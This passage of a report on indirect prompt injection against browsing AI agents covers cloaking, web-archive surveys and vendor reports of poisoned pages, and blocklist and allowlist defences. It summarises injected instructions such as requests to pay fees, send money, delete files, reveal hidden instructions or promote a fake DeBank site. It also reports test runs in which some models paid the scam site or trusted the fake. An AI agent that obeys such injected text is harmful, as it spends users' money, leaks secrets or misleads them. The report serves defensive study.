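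Many attackers cannot cloak, because sending different pages to different visitors requires control of the server or of a script that the page loads. Someone who posts a comment on a forum normally has neither, and the forum shows the same comment to everyone. Defenders can therefore still obtain injections in comments, reviews and job advertisements by ordinary means. The harder cases are sites that attackers run or have broken into, and sites that load a compromised widget. Site operators, who could have cloaked, had placed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found.

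### Getting the version that the agent receives

The most direct defence against cloaking is to check the page inside the agent's own browser, after it has loaded and before the model reads it. The checker then examines the same copy as the agent, so the server cannot send it a different, clean one. The checker must also examine the same view of the page as the agent.

Checking pages in the browser has drawbacks. The check delays the task on every page, and its value depends on how accurately it recognises injections, which is a separate problem. A crawler can find a harmful page before any victim does, but a check in the browser starts only when an agent is already there, so if the check fails, the agent has had no warning to stay away.

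Browser researchers also considered detecting cloaking by comparing the page a crawler sees with the page a user receives, which would not require understanding the page. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) moved cloaking detection into the user's browser, partly because existing methods could not detect IP cloaking. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed that a search engine attach a digest, a compact summary of the page as its crawler saw it, to each search result. The user's browser would compare the digest with the page it received and warn the user if they differed substantially.

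The comparison is appealing for agents because it does not require deciding whether a sentence is an instruction. But it works less well against a short injection than against a scam. Invernizzi and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might escape detection by changing very little, such as adding one small button, but argued that such a small change would attract fewer clicks from people. This argument does not carry over to agents, because Zhang and colleagues found that a few words of text can be enough to influence them.

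Harmless differences between what the crawler and the user receive would also cause false alarms. A news page, for example, may change between the two visits. Invernizzi and colleagues' crawler also wrongly flagged some of Cloudflare's "checking your browser" pages as malicious. As more sites block agents or give them special versions of pages, comparing what agents and people receive will produce more of these errors.

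The same researchers suggested that browsers could anonymously report digests of the pages they receive to a central service. This would keep the comparison up to date and let one user's visit help protect others. The reports would also reveal something about what people read, and the researchers expected privacy concerns to be an obstacle.

Crawlers that resemble agents could find cloaked pages before users' agents reach them. Imitating an agent should be easier than imitating a person in one respect, because a defender can run the actual agent software. A convincing crawler would have to behave like an agent as well as copy its browser settings, since Wang and colleagues found that behaviour was what gave agents away. Having a model carry out realistic tasks on millions of pages would take far more computing than fetching them. A crawler might need less computing if it replayed recorded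 mouse movements and typing, but sites could learn to recognise the recordings.

A crawler that imitates an agent perfectly can still miss an attack if it visits from the wrong place or at the wrong time. The Ukrainian sites attacked only selected phones in one area, so a crawler elsewhere would have received nothing harmful. An attacker could target a single company's agents just as selectively. Agent-like crawlers are therefore better at finding broad campaigns than narrow ones.

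### Signed identity and its price

Signed identities would let sites recognise agents openly. The company that runs an agent adds a cryptographic signature to each request, and the site checks it against the company's published key. A shop could then admit agents it trusts and block other automated visitors, and an impostor could not forge the signature. Sites that rely on fingerprinting have to guess, so they may turn away a useful agent or admit a harmful bot.

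But an attacker's site can check the signature too. The attacker would then know for certain that the visitor is an agent and which company runs it, and could choose an injection accordingly. The attacker would know this before the server had sent anything, because the signature arrives with the first request. Behavioural evidence comes later, since the visitor has to type, scroll or move the mouse, and has usually received the first page by then.

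An agent could limit the exposure by signing only where it has a reason to, such as when it logs in or pays. It would then browse unfamiliar sites unsigned, and some of them might block it. The protection would depend on how easily sites can recognise unsigned agents. If behavioural fingerprinting becomes easy and common, withholding the signature will mostly protect the first page of a visit.

Signatures could also help defenders. If a company signed its security crawler's requests the same way it signs its agents' requests, an attacker could not use the signature to tell them apart. The crawler would still have to behave like an agent to avoid detection. Honest sites might object to scanners that present themselves as customers' agents, so the company would probably need to disclose the practice in general terms.

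### An agent on the user's computer or in a data centre

An agent running in the user's browser shares the user's network address and often their logged-in accounts. An agent in a company's data centre normally connects from the company's addresses or a cloud provider's. Where the agent runs therefore affects what an attacker can learn when it requests a page.

The data-centre agent is easier to recognise as automated. Cloud addresses were already on cloakers' lists in 2016, and the largest list included about 12 million addresses of hosting providers. Cloakers using those lists would have taken the agent for a scanner and hidden many scams from it. An attacker seeking agents could use the same lists to target it.

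On the other hand, the address reveals little about who the agent is working for. In VOHO, RSA could connect the redirected computers to 731 organisations, and an attacker can identify an employer from its network address in much the same way. An agent running in an employee's browser at the office exposes that address, although the address doesn't reveal that it is an agent. This may make it easier to pick out for a watering-hole attacker targeting a particular organisation.

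Running agents in the company's data centre also makes them easier to defend. The company can check each page before the model reads it, compare what a site sends to many users' agents, and apply what it finds to all of them. It can also run crawlers from the same addresses as its agents, which an outside security firm normally can't do. But the company also gets a detailed record of its users' browsing. An agent on the user's computer can keep more of that record private if the checks run there, but then a cloaked page it detects remains unknown to everyone else unless the browser reports it.

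## Poisoned pages found on the live web

An ordinary crawler can find a poisoned page if the site sends the same text to every visitor. In 2026 two research teams published searches of web archives for such pages, and several security companies described examples from their own monitoring. They found thousands of injections, but most were not attacks on the people whose agents might read them.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

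Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is one named server, such as a shop's main site or its help pages, so a company can have several.) The team searched for 3,963 phrases, because having a language model read that many pages would have cost too much. The list combined typical injection phrases from earlier research and industry reports with variants the team generated.

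A matching phrase is weak evidence of an attack, because a tutorial about prompt injection contains the same words. Two reviewers therefore sorted the matches, partly by hand, and kept only text that worked as an instruction to an AI system. They kept 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in the archive, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. But they accepted every match in response headers, because such phrases have no normal use there.

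Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that index servers reachable over the internet, added 3,312 injections, bringing the total to 15,387. The team searched these services specifically for injections, so only the archive can indicate how common injections are.

In the archive, about one page in 124,000 carried an injection. Drive-by downloads were far more common in Google's 2007 scan.

Khodayari and colleagues call their count of injections a lower bound, and the real number is certainly higher. They searched only text, using English phrases, so they missed other languages, disguised wording and instructions inside images. Common Crawl also lacks most pages behind a login, including much of social media. The search would also miss a sentence that only praises a product, even though such sentences were enough to influence deep-research agents in the experiments with Reddit and Wikipedia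 snippets.

A few sites account for many of the pages. One template, a request for a story on some topic, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, a claim that the page is the only trustworthy source on its subject, appears on 540 pages of a single host. The 54 templates therefore cover 95% of injections partly because some sites repeat the same text across many pages, and partly because the pages were found by searching for known phrases, which turns up similar texts.

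Some templates spread between sites. A request for random numbers appears on 373 hosts, and a request to repeat a fixed text forever appears on 1,018. The second template's page and host counts almost exactly match those of one type of response header, so a shared server configuration may be responsible for most of its copies.

Khodayari and colleagues suggest that defenders could achieve a lot by recognising the common templates. That would stop people who copy them, but most of the ten most common templates are meant to cause irrelevant output, an error or a refusal. An attacker who wanted to steal money could write a new instruction that this defence wouldn't recognise.

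Comments and similar posts account for only 1.8% of the archive's injections, but those injections were on 81 of the 285 hosts, more than a quarter. Site operators placed most of the injections and did so on 179 hosts, while contributors such as job advertisers did so on 25. An operator can add a line to every page at once, but a commenter usually reaches one page at a time. For an agent that visits many different sites, the share of hosts is probably the better guide to who places the injections it encounters.

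### What the injections ask for

The reviewers labelled the 15,387 injections by apparent aim. Some have more than one label, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce nonsense, an error or endless text |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse personal details or copyrighted text |
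| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word, which reveals that an AI system wrote the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Abandon the task, for no recognisable purpose |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Cite this site, or praise this product or job candidate |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the host counts suggest the two often go together. The collection has only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of them must appear in both rows. A site owner who does not want AI companies to collect the site's text may well try to feed their crawlers nonsense. The study also found crawlers and scrapers were the main targets.

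Bot detection can also serve an honest purpose. Employers have a reasonable interest in knowing whether a person wrote the answers on a job application, so a site might plant a request in the form that a human applicant would ignore, then treat any answer that follows it as automated. A browsing agent filling in the form could follow the request, and its user's application might be rejected.

The injections that most clearly threaten users involve promotion, destructive commands or data theft, and together make up at most 11% of the collection. Promotion includes 1,040 injections that push content or products and 502 that are meant to produce favourable reviews. Another 157, which the study counts under disruption, contain destructive commands, such as those that delete files or damage databases. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine target the AI system's own instructions and four target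 other secrets.

This mixture makes defence harder than it was against drive-by downloads. Pages had no legitimate reason to secretly install malware, and the owner of a hacked site usually wanted the malicious code removed. Most injections, however, are there because the site's owner wants them, often for reasons many people would accept. Blocking every page with an injection would therefore mostly block publishers who object to scrapers.

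Injections were rarest among the 10,000 most popular domains and became much more common below rank 100,000. In 2007, by contrast, infected sites were spread evenly throughout the most frequent search results. Job-listing, shopping, web-hosting and phone-service sites had elevated rates even among some of the more popular domains, while banking and air travel sites had low rates. An agent is therefore more likely to encounter an injection when shopping than when banking, though the chance is low in both cases.

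### Which agents would receive them

Many of the injections could not reach a typical browsing agent. Just over half (7,887) were in response headers, which an agent never receives if it works from the page itself. Another 2,892 were in comments, metadata and structured data (machine-readable descriptions meant mainly for search engines). Agents that read the markup would receive these, but agents that rely on screenshots would not.

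The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the team reloaded those pages in January 2026, only 236 of the injections were visible to a person. Styling hid 2,703, another 1,583 had disappeared, and the rest were on pages the team could not load. An agent that used only screenshots would have seen very few of the injections in the study.

Unit 42 reports a much higher share of visible text, 37.8% of the injections it detected. The teams' different sources and categories may explain part of the gap. For example, Unit 42 monitors web traffic through its company's security products, while more than half of Khodayari and colleagues' collection consists of headers. Until someone reconciles the figures, it would be unwise to assume that agents using screenshots are safe.

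How often a model follows the injections it receives depends partly on which model it is. In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, small models followed the injection in 8% of runs with plain text, and the other groups of models in 2.4–3.4%. Across all formats, the closed-source models followed it in 5 of 800 runs. They identified the injection as an attack in a quarter of runs, compared with fewer than 5% for the small models.

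These rates are for models that only had to summarise a page and could not click, buy or send anything. An injection could count as successful just by making the summary switch to German. The researchers acknowledge that an agent with tools could be more or less susceptible.

The sample also consisted of whatever injections people had put on the web, including pranks. It is a fair guide to the risk an agent would face from the injections the team found in late 2025, but a much weaker one to the risk from an injection that an attacker has revised until it works on a particular agent.

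### How long they last and whether they are increasing

Most of the archive's injections had been there for some time. Among the pages for which Khodayari and colleagues found an older copy, 93% already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and about two thirds a year earlier. Because the pages belong to only 285 hosts, decisions by a few operators could explain much of this persistence.

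The same figures show that about a third of the pages had acquired their injections within the past year. They do not show how much the total grew, because the sample leaves out any page that had an injection in 2024 but lost it before October 2025.

Google measured the change directly by running the same scan on several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2–3 billion pages. Its researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, then used the Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were false alarms, many of them from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

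The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google says it found only a small number of attempts at data theft, so the totals may well be low. A percentage from three months of data cannot establish a trend, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) called the increase a "sharp uptick".

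Besides pranks, Google found injections from site authors who wanted AI summaries to include useful context and from businesses that wanted assistants to recommend them. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finished loading, apparently to waste their resources. One example of attempted data theft was the site author's own experiment. Google thought a command to delete all the files on a user's machine was unlikely to work because it was so simple.

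Google saw no significant use of the much more advanced data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. This agrees with Khodayari and colleagues' finding that data theft was rare. But both teams searched Common Crawl for known phrases, so they would have missed the same attacks, including any that a site showed only to agents.

### What security companies have found

Security companies can see pages that an archive misses, because their products inspect customers' traffic, but they also sell protection against the attacks they describe. Their reports on poisoned pages are mostly collections of examples, which can show that a kind of attack exists but not how often an agent would encounter it.

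Unit 42's March 2026 report describes twelve cases in detail, including a fake betting site that calls itself the official one, a spa that wants only positive reviews, and a page that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. A scam page built to get past an automated advertising reviewer shows the most effort, with 24 attempts to inject instructions in various disguises.

In Unit 42's data, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 does not give the number of cases behind these shares. It rates severity by what an injection asks for, because it has little information about which ones succeed. It therefore rates a one-line request to delete a database as critical, although few agents that read web pages would have access to one.

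In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples of indirect prompt injection from the live web. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes all of them as attacks, but several look like the work of site owners with modest aims. One page has instructions for AI systems to send users to its own site, which Sewani calls traffic hijacking. Another has instructions to credit a particular person in summaries and mention cows. A third has a comment labelled as AI "funnies".

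In more worrying examples, one page asks for a secret key that gives access to a software service, and another tries to send the agent to a site's administration page. A logged-in agent that complied might expose information that an outsider could not normally reach. Sewani identifies no victims in any of the ten cases.

Sewani found the same wording on several domains and thought this suggested "organized tooling". Copying is a simpler explanation. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition in a far larger collection, but say their data does not show coordination. Help Net Security compared Google's report with Forcepoint's and also concluded that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

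Zscaler, another security company, gives stronger evidence of organisation in its own account of the two campaigns that Infosecurity Magazine reported in July 2026. The first campaign used a website posing as documentation for a Python library. The attacker filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the library would probably find it. Hidden text and structured data presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step in fixing an error. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency and showed human visitors the same options.

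Zscaler traced the page to an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The account had ten repositories that linked to similar websites. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, these sites asked agents for small payments for things such as settling copyright disputes and downloading market analyses. One of the sites, which sells running shoes, was already on Unit 42's list in March, so the campaign had probably been running for at least four months.

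Of the reported cases, this is the closest to an organised criminal campaign, because it had several sites, a way to attract agents, and a way to collect money. The sites shared a GitHub account, which led Zscaler from one to the others. Investigators used the same kind of trail against drive-by downloads.

The second campaign used a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The copy contained hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it first in searches for the real site. Such an injection could lead a person to a fraudulent login page even if the agent had no access to money.

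Zscaler tested both sites on 26 models. For the payment scam, it gave an agent browsing and payment tools in a sealed test environment and set no spending limit. Four models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Meta's Llama.

Zscaler tested the models on the fake DeBank site by asking which addresses they trusted. None chose the fake when the real site was among the pages provided. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it came with other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided.

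The payment test let models act on what they read, unlike Khodayari and colleagues' experiment. It shows that an injection from a live website could make some agents spend money. But Zscaler built the agent itself and removed a safeguard that a product might have, and several of the models that failed now have newer versions. Zscaler's claim that the tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact" goes too far, because they involved no real user's agent.

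The vendors' lists overlap, so adding them together would count some pages twice. The running-shoe site is one example. Another is the page that requests $5,000, which appears in both Unit 42's report and Forcepoint's.

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have begun to develop and advertise tools for indirect prompt injection. The trade publication eSecurity Planet describes these tools in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). The article credits the finding to research that the security company Proofpoint published in July 2026, so it is not independent evidence of the tools.

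Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Proofpoint includes samples of the tools' output, but doubts that an agent would process the instructions in one PDF as the attacker intended, and calls the techniques "still experimental".

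Only the web page generator clearly concerns passive exposure, because an attacker would send the emails, invitations and attached PDFs to chosen victims. Proofpoint also says criminals plan to put injections in advertisements that other websites load. That would bring back one of the main routes for drive-by downloads, but the report shows only a sample advertisement, not a campaign.

The trade Proofpoint describes resembles the early exploit kit trade in that one criminal builds a tool and others pay to use it. Prices start below Blackhole's monthly rental. However, these tools only write an injection into a file or page. Proofpoint reports nothing like Blackhole's choice of an exploit for each visitor, no success rates, and no way for a customer to find out whether any agent followed the injected instructions.

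Proofpoint also does not describe anything like the markets in visitors and infected computers that surrounded exploit kits. An equivalent trade in agents would need sellers of agent visits and buyers for what hijacked agents could provide. For now, the advertised tools are more like software that generates phishing messages than like an exploit kit. The advertisements show only that someone hopes to sell the tools, and Proofpoint does not say how many people, if any, have bought them.

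Demand for such tools may be limited, since an injection takes little skill to write and a general-purpose AI model can write the rest of the page. SC Media notes that the payment-scam page's code has the heavy commenting typical of AI-generated code.

Proofpoint reports no product that offers injections tested against current agents and replaces them whenever a developer fixes a weakness. Such a product would give customers more for their money, because they would be paying for skilled work that they could not easily do themselves, as they did with exploit kits.

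Legal businesses may be a more immediate source of ready-made injections. Google found an elaborate promotional injection that seemed to come from an automated tool for improving websites' search rankings. If marketing companies adopt such tools widely, injections could increase quickly without criminal involvement. Agents would then give more biased recommendations, but users would not necessarily have money stolen.

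### Whether anyone has lost money

These reports describe injections that researchers found and models that followed injected instructions in tests. None documents a case in which a user's agent paid, leaked or deleted something because of a poisoned public page it read while browsing.

The payment scam that Zscaler found comes closest to evidence of a successful attack. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested. Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier scams. SC Media confirms that no payment matched the requested amount, although its headline refers to websites that "trick AI agents into crypto payments".

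*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, says that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses" and classifies the harm as having already occurred. The entry labels this text as AI-generated, and Zscaler's report does not support it. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database could mistake a test result for a theft.

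The wallet does not prove that nobody paid, because the page also accepted cards, and card payments leave no public record. Zscaler's director of security research told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A user who noticed a $3 charge might assume that the agent had needed to pay it. Losses from biased recommendations would be even harder to detect, because the user receives a real product and may never learn that a better one was available.

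There may also have been few losses so far. Proofpoint expected criminals to be slow to target AI systems while deceiving people still works well, and it has seen less of a shift than many security leaders anticipated. That could change as more people give agents access to their money and accounts. The companies that run the agents are in the best position to notice, since they can compare what an agent read with what it did next. An outside researcher who finds a poisoned page usually can't tell whether any agent has opened it.

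## Blocklists of dangerous addresses

A researcher who finds a poisoned page can try to keep agents away from it by reporting its address to a blocklist. That one report can then protect everyone whose software checks the list before opening a page. Google's blocklist, Safe Browsing, covers sites that trick people into doing something dangerous (such as typing a password into a fake bank page) and sites that host malware or offer unwanted software. It is the default protection in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, according to *PhishLang* (2024), while Microsoft's Edge uses a similar service called SmartScreen.

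### How Safe Browsing checks an address

Safe Browsing uses hashes so that the browser doesn't have to send Google every address the user opens, which would give Google a record of the user's browsing. A hash function turns any text into a string of bytes of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the text gives a completely different one. Safe Browsing's hashes are 32 bytes long, but the browser stores only the first four bytes for each dangerous address.

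Suppose an agent's browser is about to open `A.b.com/x/../1/2.html?param=1#top`, an untidy version of an example in Google's *URLs and Hashing*. The browser checks the address in six steps under the procedure in Google's *Local List Mode*.

1. The browser rewrites the address in a standard form, so that trivial variations do not get past the list. It puts the host name in lower case, removes `x/../` (which means "go into folder x and come out again"), and drops `#top`, which only marks a position on the page. The result is `a.b.com/1/2.html?param=1`.
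2. It makes shorter versions by leaving off parts of the address. For the host `a.b.com` there are four: the full address, the address without `?param=1`, the folder `a.b.com/1/`, and the whole site, `a.b.com/`. The same four paths on `b.com` bring the total to eight.
3. It computes the hash of each version and takes the first four bytes, called the prefix.
4. It looks for the eight prefixes in its local list. If none is there, the page opens and Google receives nothing.
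5. If one matches, say the prefix for `b.com/1/`, the browser sends those four bytes to Google. The server returns every full hash on its list that begins with them.
6. The browser compares these with the full hashes it computed itself. If the hash of `b.com/1/` is among them, the page counts as unsafe. Otherwise the match was a coincidence and the page opens.

A four-byte prefix has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the web has far more addresses than that, so Google cannot tell from a prefix alone which page the user is opening. Accidental matches are too rare to slow anyone down. With a million prefixes in the local list, a page with eight versions of its address would produce one about once in 540 visits.

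A longer address can have up to 30 versions. The shorter versions let a single entry cover one page, a folder or a whole site. But no entry can cover less than a page, so Safe Browsing cannot list one comment in a forum thread.

Until 2024, Chrome refreshed its local blocklist every 30 to 60 minutes. According to Google (2024), most unsafe sites by then existed for less than 10 minutes, so many had disappeared before their addresses reached users' browsers. Chrome now checks most addresses with Google's server at the moment of the visit, a change Li and Bawa (2024) announced on March 14 in *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*.

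With the new check, the browser contacts Google unless the address is on a list of probably harmless sites, whereas previously it did so only if the address seemed to be on the list of dangerous ones. To protect privacy, the browser encrypts the prefixes and sends them through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can see the user's network address but not the prefixes, and Google can see the prefixes but not the network address. If the server fails to answer, Chrome goes back to the local list for a while.

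According to Google's *Real Time Mode*, addresses on the harmless list still get the older, local check. One entry on that list can cover a whole site, so a poisoned comment on a well-known forum would probably get only the older check. An hour's delay hardly matters for a comment that stays up for months. It would be a much bigger problem if nobody ever added the thread to the blocklist.

Two features designed for people would need to change for agents. If the local check finds a match but the request to Google fails, the browser treats the page as safe, because otherwise a network fault could block harmless pages. Google was also planning to let pages load while the real-time check was still running. A person who sees a page just before the warning appears has probably lost nothing, but a model may already have read the injection. An agent's developer could hold the page back until the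 check finishes, which would slow the task slightly.

### How quickly dangerous pages reach the list

Real-time checks deliver the list faster, but Google still has to find the page first. In 2012, Grier and colleagues measured how long this took for exploit kits by comparing when Google listed exploit domains with records of when people looked those domains up. Only 22% of the domains were on the list. The median listed domain drew traffic for 17 hours before Google listed it and for another 11 hours afterwards.

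The domains on the list were also easier to catch, because they stayed in use for a median of two days, compared with 2.5 hours for all exploit domains. Most exploit domains were therefore in use for less time than Google typically needed to list one.

Users were better protected than the 22% suggests. Google's system had found the other 78% through entry pages and intermediate links it had already identified, and a browser that blocks the entry page never reaches the exploit. How much this helped depends on how quickly Google listed the entry pages, but the 17-hour figure covers only exploit domains.

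Later studies of phishing also found large gaps. After *PhishLang* reported phishing pages that the services had missed, Safe Browsing's coverage of pages that used JavaScript to evade detection rose from 35% to 73%. *ReDence* (2026), which presents a system for detecting online scams, also reported 4,042 confirmed scam sites to four services.

| Service | Coverage before the reports | Coverage seven days later |
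|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% |

A week after a direct report, every service still missed more than half of the sites. The reports may explain only part of the improvement, since Google explicitly credited them in 83 cases while its coverage grew by about 675 sites. The sample may lean towards scams that existing services tend to miss, because the researchers' detector had found the sites.

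Coverage depended more on the type of scam than on the choice of service. Before the reports, Safe Browsing covered 44.1% of the sites that tried to steal passwords but only 7.9% of the others. Norton's figures were 49.9% and 11.2%.

Some blocklists add dangerous addresses much later than others. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) took phishing domains listed by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, and checked when other lists added them. Phishing.Database added them a median of 64 days later, and Phishunt.io a median of 931 days later. A developer who connects an agent to a slow blocklist could therefore get very little protection.

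### Whether AI browsers use the existing lists

Developers can use an existing list instead of building their own. Safe Browsing is free for non-commercial use, and Google Cloud's Web Risk is the commercial version. Web Risk's simplest option is free for the first 100,000 addresses a month and then costs $0.50 per thousand, but it sends Google the full address of each page. A developer who wants to keep users' browsing private can download the hashed lists for free and pay only to confirm matches.

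Two security companies tested AI browsers in 2025, and they disagree about Comet, Perplexity's browser. Guardio reported in *Scamlexity*, from August, that Safe Browsing was active in Comet but flagged neither of two harmful sites. One was a fake Walmart shop Guardio built for the test. In some runs, Comet's agent bought a watch there with the user's saved card details, and in others it refused or asked the user to complete the purchase. The other was a real phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo and had been online for several days.

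LayerX, which sells a browser add-on that blocks phishing, opened 100 recently reported phishing pages in five browsers. In October 2025, it ran a similar test on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas with 103 attacks.

| Browser | Share of harmful pages blocked |
|---|---|
| Edge | 54% |
| Chrome | 47% |
| Dia | 46% |
| Comet | 7% |
| Genspark | 7% |
| ChatGPT Atlas (later test) | 5.8% |

Dia blocked almost exactly the same pages as Chrome, so it was evidently using Google's Safe Browsing list. Comet and Genspark blocked a page only when its security certificate was faulty, and they never showed the red warning that Chrome displays for a listed address. LayerX concluded that neither browser used Safe Browsing, although Comet's settings page showed it as turned on.

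LayerX has better evidence on this point than Guardio. Chrome blocked nearly half of LayerX's test pages, so a browser with the same list should have blocked those pages too. Guardio's two sites were not on Google's list, so Comet would have opened them whether or not it checked the list. Both companies sell protection against the failures they describe, but others could easily repeat the comparison with Chrome.

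The LayerX tests used pages meant to deceive people, and LayerX seems to have opened the pages itself instead of giving an agent a task. The tests show whether a developer had connected an existing blocklist, but not how well a blocklist would work against injections.

It is unclear whether the gaps have closed. OpenAI's release notes for Atlas from October 2025 to March 2026, *ChatGPT Atlas*, mention no blocklist or phishing protection. When OpenAI withdrew Atlas, its agentic browsing was due to move to the ChatGPT desktop app (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of deployed agents, found no documented containment for Comet beyond measures against prompt injection. Either OpenAI or Perplexity could have added a blocklist without documenting it.

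Safe Browsing protects Chrome's agent. Parker says it runs alongside a separate classifier that checks each page for injections, so Google evidently does not rely on the address list to detect them.

### What a list of poisoned pages would contain

Google's public lists have no category for prompt injection. The categories in Google Cloud's *ThreatType* are malware, unwanted software, and social engineering, which has a second list with wider coverage. Firefox's copy of the newest Safe Browsing protocol, viewable on Searchfox, also has a category for potentially harmful apps. Agent companies may keep private lists of poisoned pages, but those would protect only their own users.

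Some poisoned pages would fit the existing categories. The fake DeBank site that Zscaler found imitates a real service, so Google could list it as social engineering whether its victim is a person or an agent. A comment that only an AI system would act on fits less well, because the protocol defines phishing as tricking "the viewer" into giving away information.

If Google or anyone else created a category for injections, delays in listing pages would do less harm than they did with exploit kits. Many of the known injections stayed up for months, so a list that took a week to add their pages would still have blocked them for most of that time. The list would also contain the pages that agents open, which is where Grier and colleagues wanted defenders to concentrate.

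But hardly anyone was blocking those long-lasting injections. Attackers replaced exploit domains every few hours largely because of blocklists and takedowns. Someone whose poisoned page was listed could copy the text to a new address for almost nothing, and probably would. Site owners who only want to deter scrapers would be more likely to keep their pages at the same address, but there is the least reason to list those pages.

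Site owners placed most of the archive's injections, and the user may need their sites. For example, a shop might add text to its product pages asking AI crawlers not to reuse the descriptions. If the agent blocked the site, the shop would lose a customer and the user's task would be left unfinished, even though the request does the user no harm.

The maintainers of a list would therefore need a definition of harm that site owners could accept and reviewers could apply consistently. Google tested for drive-by downloads by checking whether malware arrived on a test machine. Injections have no equivalent test, because the same text may affect one model and not another. The purpose of the text also matters, since a request that helps an employer detect bots is at best a nuisance in a product review. In *ReDence*, coverage was much lower for all other kinds of scam than for password theft. This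 may be because the other categories are less well defined, but password pages could also just be easier to detect.

A narrow definition looks more practical. A list could cover only injections meant to take money, destroy data or obtain secrets, which few site owners would defend. But it would then leave out most promotional injections, which are much more common and could lead users to buy the wrong product.

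Poisoned comments and reviews are difficult to blocklist under any definition. Safe Browsing could list one thread without listing the whole forum, but readers' agents would lose every useful post in that thread. The thread would also stay blocked longer than necessary if a moderator deleted the poisoned comment and nobody rechecked the entry.

Google appears to have done little about other harmful content on reputable sites. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked PDF files that use bait such as free ebooks or fake captcha tests to get people to click. In 17 months of daily lookups, Safe Browsing listed 0.4% of the files' addresses. Of those, 99.7% were on hosts whose type the researchers could not determine, and they infer that Google took no action against such files on well-known, reputable domains. Google has reason to be cautious, since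 wrongly listing a popular site would affect many people. But forums and review sites also let attackers reach agents without having to attract them.

The list would miss some of the worst pages too, because a site that cloaks can show reviewers a clean copy.

### Alternatives to blocking

Software can respond to a match on the list without ending the visit. Google's instructions for real-time checks suggest showing a warning or asking the user for extra confirmation. These milder responses would let developers act on weaker evidence, because a mistaken match would not block a useful site.

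The least disruptive option would be to warn the model that the page may contain an injection and let it continue. Chen and colleagues found that models that follow an injection can usually identify it as an attack, so existing evidence gives little reason to rely on a warning. A warning might still help, but it would be safer for ordinary software to act on it, for example by blocking payments until the user approves them.

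**Read-only access** limits what the agent can do on a doubtful site. In Parker's design for Chrome, each task has two sets of origins, an origin being roughly one website. The agent can read pages from both sets but can click and type only on sites in the second. A separate component that receives no untrusted web content decides which sites belong in each set. An agent comparing kettles could read a little-known review site but not fill in a form there. Chrome's first version tracked only the second set.

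The restriction helps most when the attacker wants the agent to act on the poisoned site itself. It doesn't prevent a biased recommendation, since reading the page is enough to influence the model. Text from a read-only site can also affect what the agent does on another site where it is allowed to act. If the injection is in a customer review at the shop where the agent is buying the kettle, the agent needs to click on the poisoned site to make the purchase.

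OpenAI offered a related restriction in Atlas by letting users run the agent logged out, so that it could not use their accounts without specific approval. This would limit what an injection could access, but it would also make the agent less useful for tasks that involve those accounts.

Chrome also keeps a list of sites to protect from a misled agent, such as those for banking or personal medical information. The agent must ask the user before opening them. This seems a better use of a list than trying to record every poisoned page, because banks seldom change their addresses and the check doesn't depend on anyone having already discovered the injection. A user who asked the agent to buy a kettle would also have good reason to refuse when it asks to open their bank account.

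**An allowlist** is the reverse of a blocklist and lets the agent open only approved addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company did not simply approve well-known sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link that begins on an approved site can end on an attacker's. People also use many sites beyond the most popular ones, and frequent warnings would teach them to click through without thinking.

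OpenAI's system checks whether the exact address is in a record of public addresses found by an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it is, the agent can load it automatically. If not, the system tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user and lets them decide.

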